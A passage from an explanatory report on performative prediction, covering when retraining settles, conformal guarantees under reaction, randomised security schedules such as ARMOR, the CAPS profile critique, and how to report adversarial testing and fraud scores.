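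No one could find the better forecast from the bank's past records alone. Runs happened about half the time while the forecaster announced figures near 50%, so a forecast of 0% would have a squared error of about 0.5 on those records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a predictor performatively stable if no alternative does better on the data the predictor itself produced, and performatively optimal if no alternative would do better after people had reacted to that alternative. The forecaster near 50% is, for practical purposes, stable but far from optimal.

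Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a system can become more accurate either by learning how people currently behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Calibration alone doesn't show how much of a system's accuracy comes from steering, or whether the people it steers are better off.

### People who want to be unpredictable

The shop employee could predict the thief because she kept her prediction secret. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, that even secrecy fails against someone determined to be unpredictable. A predictor might know every relevant fact and law and be able to calculate whether a man will turn left or right. But if the man has the same knowledge and ability, he can work out the prediction without hearing it and turn the other way. Scriven concluded that such behaviour is unpredictable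 in principle, even if earlier causes fully determine it.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument assumes both people can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out the result of the man's reasoning, and he has to reproduce hers, so the time each needs depends on how much reasoning the other does. The argument works only if some pair of time limits gives both of them enough time, and Scriven hadn't shown that any does.

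If working out someone's reasoning always takes more steps than the reasoning itself, the predictor needs more steps than the man uses, and he needs more than she uses. They can't both have more than the other. Whoever has a big enough advantage succeeds, which means either she predicts him or he escapes her.

The reply refutes Scriven's claim of unpredictability in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict a determined opponent in practice. That depends on which side can model the other. In the Go experiments, the attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its moves, while KataGo chose moves as if its opponent played like KataGo. This made KataGo the more predictable player, even though it was the stronger one.

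The reply also doesn't help a predictor who announces the prediction. A man who hears that he will turn left can turn right without calculating anything. He can make even secret predictions harder by tossing a coin to choose his direction, like the rock-paper-scissors player who rolls a die.

A system that acts on a prediction partly reveals it, so in practice secret and announced predictions are not clearly separate. If a bank blocks a thief's payment, he can infer that its fraud score was high, even if nobody tells him what it was.

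### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A self-defeating prediction may have the effect the forecaster hoped for. Many organisations repaired their computers before the year 2000 because experts had warned of widespread failures, and the repairs helped prevent those failures.

Ordinary measures of accuracy can penalise a useful warning. Suppose a school's system gives each of 100 students a 30% chance of graduating. Counsellors help all of them, and 80 graduate. The forecasts look 50 percentage points too low, and their Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But without the warning, about 30 of the students would have graduated.

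The system could avoid this problem by stating two probabilities, 30% without help and 80% with it. Both can be correct, although no single announced figure could be. But the first is hard to check if every student with a low figure gets help. A useless system could also appear to have worked. If the students had an 80% chance of graduating all along, 80 of them would have graduated after an unnecessary warning too. To tell the two cases apart, the school would need to know what happened to similar students who got no help, perhaps because the counsellors ran out of time.

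A bank faces the same uncertainty when fraud becomes less common among payments that score 94%. Some thieves may have given up, which is a success, or they may have disguised their payments. The fraud rate at that score could fall by the same amount either way.

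## Methods that hold up when people adapt

A bank that sees less fraud among the payments its system scored as high-risk can retrain the system on recent cases, even if it doesn't know why the fraud fell. Most organisations deal with lost accuracy this way. Retraining works when people react mildly and in the same way each time. It can keep failing indefinitely when people react more strongly or when an opponent keeps learning.

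### Retraining on recent data

Suppose the navigation service announces a 94% chance of a jam on the bridge, records how often jams then happen, and makes that frequency its next forecast. With the response function $r(p) = 1 - 0.5p$, its forecasts run

$$94\%,\ 53\%,\ 73.5\%,\ 63\%,\ 68\%,\ 66\%, \dots$$

and settle at 67%, the accurate figure. Each update halves the remaining distance, because a change of one point in the forecast changes the chance of a jam by half a point.

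Now suppose drivers react more strongly, so that $r(p) = 1 - 1.2p$, cut off at 0. After a forecast of 94% there are no jams, so the service announces 0%. Everyone then uses the bridge, jams are certain, and the service announces 100%. The forecasts keep swinging between 0% and 100%. A forecast of about 45% would be accurate, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it. Even if the service started at 46%, its forecasts would be swinging between 0% and 100% after about 25 updates.

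Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced the theory of performative prediction, worked out when retraining settles. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, $D(\theta)$ for the cases that arise while the model is in use, and $\ell$ for its loss on a case. Retraining picks the settings with the lowest average loss on the latest cases:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

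A performatively stable model is one that this step leaves unchanged. The main theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from the best one, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For a single probability graded by squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. It is 0.5 for the first group of drivers and 1.2 for the second.

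Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this theorem with the fixed-point results of 1954, which showed that an accurate forecast exists. The theorem adds a procedure for finding it. The procedure can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions is dropped, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a counterexample for each. In one of them, the loss is linear and retraining jumps between two extremes however weakly people react.

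Another simulation modeled loan applicants using records of 18,357 real borrowers. The simulated applicants could alter three of their ten recorded details, such as the number of open credit lines. Repeated retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when these details were hard to change, but failed to settle when they were easy to change. A method that adjusts the model only slightly in each round also settled in some cases, although none of them met the condition under which its theorem guarantees this. Such conditions therefore aren't always necessary. The applicants followed an assumed formula, so the simulation doesn't show how real borrowers would react.

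An organisation can make retraining steadier by keeping older data. If the second navigation service averages its last forecast with the latest frequency of jams, its forecast goes from 94% to 47% and then to 45%, where it stays. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds leads to a stable model for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone.

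Averaging cannot produce a single stable forecast if people's response jumps in a way that makes every announced figure wrong. The student in the earlier example had an 80% chance of graduating if the announced figure was below 50% and a 30% chance otherwise, so retraining on the latest outcomes would alternate between 30% and 80% forever. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) achieve stability by choosing at random among all the models trained so far. Their proof assumes nothing about how people respond, but it needs a training method with vanishing regret, which means that in the long run its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model on the same data. In the student example, retraining on all outcomes so far has this property. The result is stable, but the forecasts gather around 50%, the same nearly useless figure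 that did not show which students would get help.

Retraining also requires outcomes, which a lender sees only for the applicants it accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on those applicants can mislead the lender and remove the guarantee that retraining will settle on a stable model. A bank that screens payments could reduce the same problem by investigating a random sample of payments at every score, including those it blocks.

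For this report's subject, the theory's most serious limitation is that it assumes people always react to the same model in the same way, whenever an organisation uses it. A thief who knows more this month than last violates that assumption, as did the attackers that resumed training after each repair to KataGo.

Some methods, like the manipulation-aware rule in Kenya, anticipate how people will react, so the organisation doesn't have to wait for damage before responding. These methods depend on a good model of how people behave. Lv and colleagues describe "under-defence", the opposite of the over-cautious school's mistake. People who overestimate their chances or fear rejection may change their details more than a rational person would, and so get past a rule designed to stop rational people.

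### Guarantees that allow for a reaction

A lender may not need an accurate probability for every applicant if it can keep its losses below a chosen limit. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to do this for a system that accepts low-risk applicants automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers.

The lender begins with the strictest cut-off, which sends everyone to a reviewer, and loosens it in steps. At each step it collects outcomes under the current cut-off and chooses the loosest new one for which

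$$\text{estimated loss} + \text{sampling margin} + \tau \times \text{change in cut-off} \leq \text{limit}.$$

The last term on the left allows for applicants' reaction to the change. Suppose the limit is 30%, the data suggest a loss of 20% at the new cut-off, and the sampling margin is 3 points. If $\tau$ is 1.4 and the cut-off moves by 0.05, the allowance for reaction is 7 points. The total is then exactly 30%, so the lender can make the change. The lender stops moving the cut-off when further steps would be too small to matter.

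The method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 90%, that the expected loss stays within the limit at every step. This guarantee holds only if $\tau$ is at least as large as the true strength of the reaction, which the lender usually doesn't know. Li and colleagues suggest estimating a range for $\tau$ from knowledge of the problem and choosing a high enough value. A higher value is safer but makes the lender move more slowly.

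A test of the method used real credit records and simulated how applicants would react. Any applicant who could get below the cut-off by reducing their predicted risk by 0.3 did so. The method kept the loss within 30% whenever $\tau$ was large enough for the guarantee to apply, and also for some smaller values. But this limit was generous, because it allowed up to 30% of all applicants to be people whom the system accepted automatically and who then fell seriously behind on payments. About half the applicants in the data fell behind, so the system could have accepted around 60% of those who did and stayed within the limit. The method can also fail to find any useful cut-off, and it then sends everyone to human review.

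Another kind of guarantee is a 90% prediction set, a range or list of outcomes that should contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time. The usual way to build one, split conformal prediction, sets aside some past cases and measures how far the model missed in each. If 90% of the misses were below $200, the range for each new case runs from $200 below the prediction to $200 above it. The method doesn't require knowing the distribution of the data, but the new cases must come from the same source as the old ones.

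Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, adapt the method to people who react. The organisation retrains until the model nearly settles, puts that model into use, and only then collects the cases for measuring misses. If $L$ is the strength of the reaction and the model is still a distance $d$ from the stable one, a 90% set contains the true outcome at least

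$$90\% - L \times d$$

of the time once people have reacted to the stable model. With $L = 0.5$ and $d = 0.04$, that is 88%.

The amount of data needed for the guarantee grows with the strength of the reaction, $L$, roughly in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$. This is 4 times the usual amount at $L = 0.5$ and 100 times at $L = 0.9$. At $L = 1$ or above, no method can guarantee sets that are both valid and informative for every possible reaction of that strength.

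The proof uses two almost identical worlds. With 1,000 observations, the event's chance might be 0.05 percentage points above the announced figure in one world and 0.05 points below it in the other, except close to 0% and 100%. That is too few observations to tell the worlds apart reliably, yet repeated retraining would end at nearly 100% in one and nearly 0% in the other. A forecaster that can't tell which world it is in must list both "fraud" and "honest" as possible outcomes, which is useless to a bank.

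This is consistent with Perdomo's proof that some forms of calibration are always achievable. A 50% forecast may be calibrated, but a 90% prediction set based on it must include both outcomes.

An error in estimating how people will respond shifts the settled figure most when the prediction is self-fulfilling. When $L = 0.5$, a one-point error can then shift the figure by two points. For the drivers avoiding the bridge, the same error shifts it by only two-thirds of a point, because their reaction works against the forecast.

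In simulations, the amount of data needed rose with $L$ much as the theory predicts. Mahrous and Di Pietro also tested their method on credit records with simulated manipulation. Ordinary prediction sets, based on data from before the manipulation, fell well below their 90% target as manipulation increased. The adapted sets stayed close to 90% but were wider. The guarantee is an average over the whole population, so the sets could still fail often for a small group such as thieves.

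To use the method, an organisation has to estimate $L$, perhaps through a pilot. In a simple lending model, $L$ is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the concentration of applicants near the cut-off. If a loan changes that chance by 10 percentage points, and each percentage point of the score near the cut-off contains 3% of applicants, $L$ is 0.3. If $L$ is too high, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend reducing how much the prediction influences decisions, since more data won't help. A pilot can still give a misleading estimate if opponents hold back during it or learn better tactics afterwards.

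### Choosing at random

A defender can sometimes limit the damage without estimating how the attacker will react. In the two-target example, a successful attack causes a loss of 10 at A or 6 at B, and a guard cuts the chance of success to 0.2. Always guarding A leaves an expected loss of 6 from an attack on B.

Suppose the defender instead places the guard at A with probability $q$ and at B otherwise. This is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. The expected losses are

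$$\text{attack on A: } 10 - 8q, \qquad \text{attack on B: } 1.2 + 4.8q.$$

They are equal at $q = 0.6875$, where both are 4.5.

| Chance that the guard is at A | Expected loss from an attack on A | Expected loss from an attack on B | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.00 | 3.60 | 6.00 |
| 68.75% | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 94% | 2.48 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The loss of 4.5 is a worst-case guarantee, a bound that holds whatever the opponent does. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, and the attacker may know that the odds are 68.75%. He must not know where the guard is today. If he always finds out, he attacks the other target, and the expected loss rises to

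$$0.6875 \times 6 + 0.3125 \times 10 = 7.25,$$

which is worse than leaving the guard at A. Compared with the fixed guard, randomising pays as long as the attacker learns the day's position less than about 55% of the time. Compared with fences at both targets, which limit the loss to 5, he must learn it less than 18% of the time.

Randomising the guard's position loses more than necessary when attackers are predictable. If 94% of attackers chose A whatever the defender did, keeping the guard at A would reduce the expected loss to 2.24, half the figure for randomising. The guarantee also covers only the targets in the calculation, so an attacker who finds a third target will never face a guard there.

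### Passenger profiles and airport patrols

A fixed security rule can fail when opponents are able to test it. In the late 1990s, US airlines began using CAPS, a system that selected passengers for extra screening by comparing them with a secret profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, pointed out that passengers can tell when they have been selected. A terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights, see who is selected, and assign the attack to someone who never is. Using probability calculations and computer simulation, they argued that CAPS was less secure than random searches.

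A small calculation shows why. Suppose the airport can search 8% of passengers. Random searches catch any attacker 8% of the time, however many test flights he takes. Suppose a profile selects any given attacker with a 50% chance, and always treats the same person in the same way. The profile looks six times as good. But a group of five can find a member whom the profile ignores unless it selects all five, which happens with probability

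$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%.$$

Against this group, random searches are more than twice as likely to catch the attacker.

Whether the profile does worse than random searches overall depends on how many attackers test it first. With these figures, the profile still catches more attackers unless about 90% of them belong to groups that test it. If it selected attackers only 16% of the time, random searches would do better once about half belonged to such groups. *Carnival Booth* therefore makes a strong case against relying on a fixed profile to stop organised groups, but it doesn't show that profiles are useless against everyone. Chakrabarti and Strauss had no data on real attackers, and the real profile was secret.

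Random searches can cover some places or people more often than others. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that draws up random schedules for road checkpoints and for dog patrols in the terminals (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). Police estimate how much harm an attack on each place would do and what different kinds of attacker would gain. The program assumes that attackers can watch long enough to learn how likely each place is to be guarded. It chooses the probabilities with the best expected result for the police, then uses them to draw a random schedule. More valuable terminals get more patrols, but observers can't predict exactly when the patrols will come.

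ARMOR's designers measured how quickly it produced schedules and how well those schedules performed in their model, where they did better than schedules that gave every place an equal chance. This comparison uses the same kind of estimates that the program uses to choose its odds, so it can't show whether those estimates are right. Nobody measured a reduction in terrorist attacks, which are too rare at a single airport for such a comparison. Counts of arrests or seized weapons wouldn't show whether the schedules work either, because a better schedule may catch more offenders, or it may deter them and leave fewer to catch.

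People are bad at being random, as the rock-paper-scissors players were, so a police officer who writes the schedule by hand may fall into a pattern that others can predict. The program avoids this by having a computer draw the schedule at random, provided that nobody leaks it.

### Testing by people who try to win

An organisation can also use adversarial testing, which means hiring people to attack its system before real opponents do. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failure to find one is much harder to interpret.

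Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that attempts like theirs succeed less than 1% of the time, but they have learned little about kinds of attempts they didn't think of. The attacker's 1,000 straight losses to the repaired KataGo would have supported the same conclusion, yet a new round of training then produced the ring attack.

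Published defences for image classifiers have often failed in this way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recent defences against images altered to cause mistakes. Seven of them appeared strong because they made standard attacks fail without removing the underlying weakness. Attacks designed for those seven defeated six completely and one partly. The original tests had measured resistance only to attackers who didn't adapt to the defence.

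Readers learn very little from a bare statement that a system "passed adversarial testing". A useful report gives the hours, attempts and computing the testers used, because a week's search by one person can't rule out what a team might find in a year. It also describes the testers' access, because those who see exact scores can improve an attack step by step, and those with a copy of the model can practise in private. Finally, it gives the date of the tests, the version tested, and whether the testers could try again after each repair.

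For example, a bank might report that four testers spent 400 hours on the March version of its system, saw only whether the system accepted each payment, and made 3,000 attempts. Their best method got 12% of test frauds through. After the bank fixed this weakness, the testers had another 100 hours and found no method that got more than 2% through. A reader can then judge whether real thieves are likely to have more time or better access. Thieves can also spread the cost of a search over many thefts, so an attack that costs $20,000 to discover may be worthwhile even if each theft brings in only $500.

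AI reviewers told to look for faults can also help, as they did with the software repairs, but a reviewer built on the same model as the system may miss the same faults.

### How much of a rule to disclose

Any extra detail that helps testers would also help thieves, so organisations often keep their rules secret. The Kenyan experiment showed that secrecy can protect accuracy. If a bank keeps its list of warning signs secret, thieves may take months to work out how to avoid them.

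People affected by these decisions have good reasons to want to know how they are made. If a bank blocks a payment by mistake, the customer can't correct a wrong address or explain an unusual purchase without knowing what caused the problem. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Secrecy can also be unfair, because applicants with money or connections may learn the rule while others don't.

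Disclosure also helps the institution. Appeals reveal some of the outcomes that blocking hides, and outsiders may notice errors that staff missed. But the bank has to interpret appeals carefully, because honest customers are more likely to complain than thieves.

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that are easy to fake and have no bearing on the true outcome. If people can meet a requirement only by lowering their risk, such as by paying off debt, telling them about it may do good. A lender can also explain an individual refusal without publishing every weight in its formula. Someone who learns that high debt was the main reason can check the record or reduce the debt, and a swindler gains little from knowing it. Refusals based on something easily faked are harder to explain safely, because any useful explanation also helps people get round the rule. Putting less weight on such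 details from the start, as the manipulation-aware rule in Kenya did, partly solves this problem.

Cryptographers have long preferred systems that stay secure when everything except the key is public. The random guard has this property because the defender can publish the two targets, their values and the odds, and has to hide only the day's draw. Most scoring rules lack it because a thief who knows the full formula can calculate his own score. A bank can use part of this approach by adding random checks at every score and publishing how often they happen, so that thieves know no disguise is completely safe.

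### Restating a bare 94%

Even a good defence leaves some uncertainty about how people will react, and a single percentage hides it. A bank can state what the figure depends on. For the fraud system, a fuller version of "94% likely to be fraud" might read:

> Of 1,000 payments with this score between January and March 2026, 94% were fraud, give or take 1.5 percentage points. All came from this bank's customers and were made before thieves knew about the system. If 10% to 70% of the thieves behind such payments learn to disguise them, the share that is fraud will fall to between 93% and 82%. The share of fraud among payments scored 2% will then rise to between 3% and 8%.

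The date shows when the evidence was collected, so readers can ask what has changed since. The description of the population shows other banks that the figure may not apply to their own customers. The last two sentences matter most for adaptation, and they cover both low and high scores.

The margin of 1.5 points reflects only the number of payments, while the range from 82% to 93% comes from assumptions about thieves. Reporting the two as one interval would make the second look as well founded as the first. The bank should therefore give its source for the 10% and 70%, such as adversarial testing or the spread of disguises after an earlier system was introduced.

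The bank can also state how many thieves would have to adapt before its decisions changed. Blocking payments scored 94% remains worthwhile until about 75% of the thieves adapt, at which point 80% of those payments are fraud. If staff investigate any group of payments in which more than 5% are fraud, the payments scored 2% reach that level when only about a third of the thieves adapt. Someone who rejects the bank's range can still use these figures, because they need to judge only whether the share of thieves who adapt is likely to pass a particular level.

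Sometimes nobody has enough evidence to give even a range for a system's success rate. Suppose a game-playing program calculates a 99% chance of winning, and it has won 990 of 1,000 games against players who had never seen it. If no one has tested it against players who could practise against it, its developers can report the 990 wins and say that its success rate against prepared opponents is unknown.
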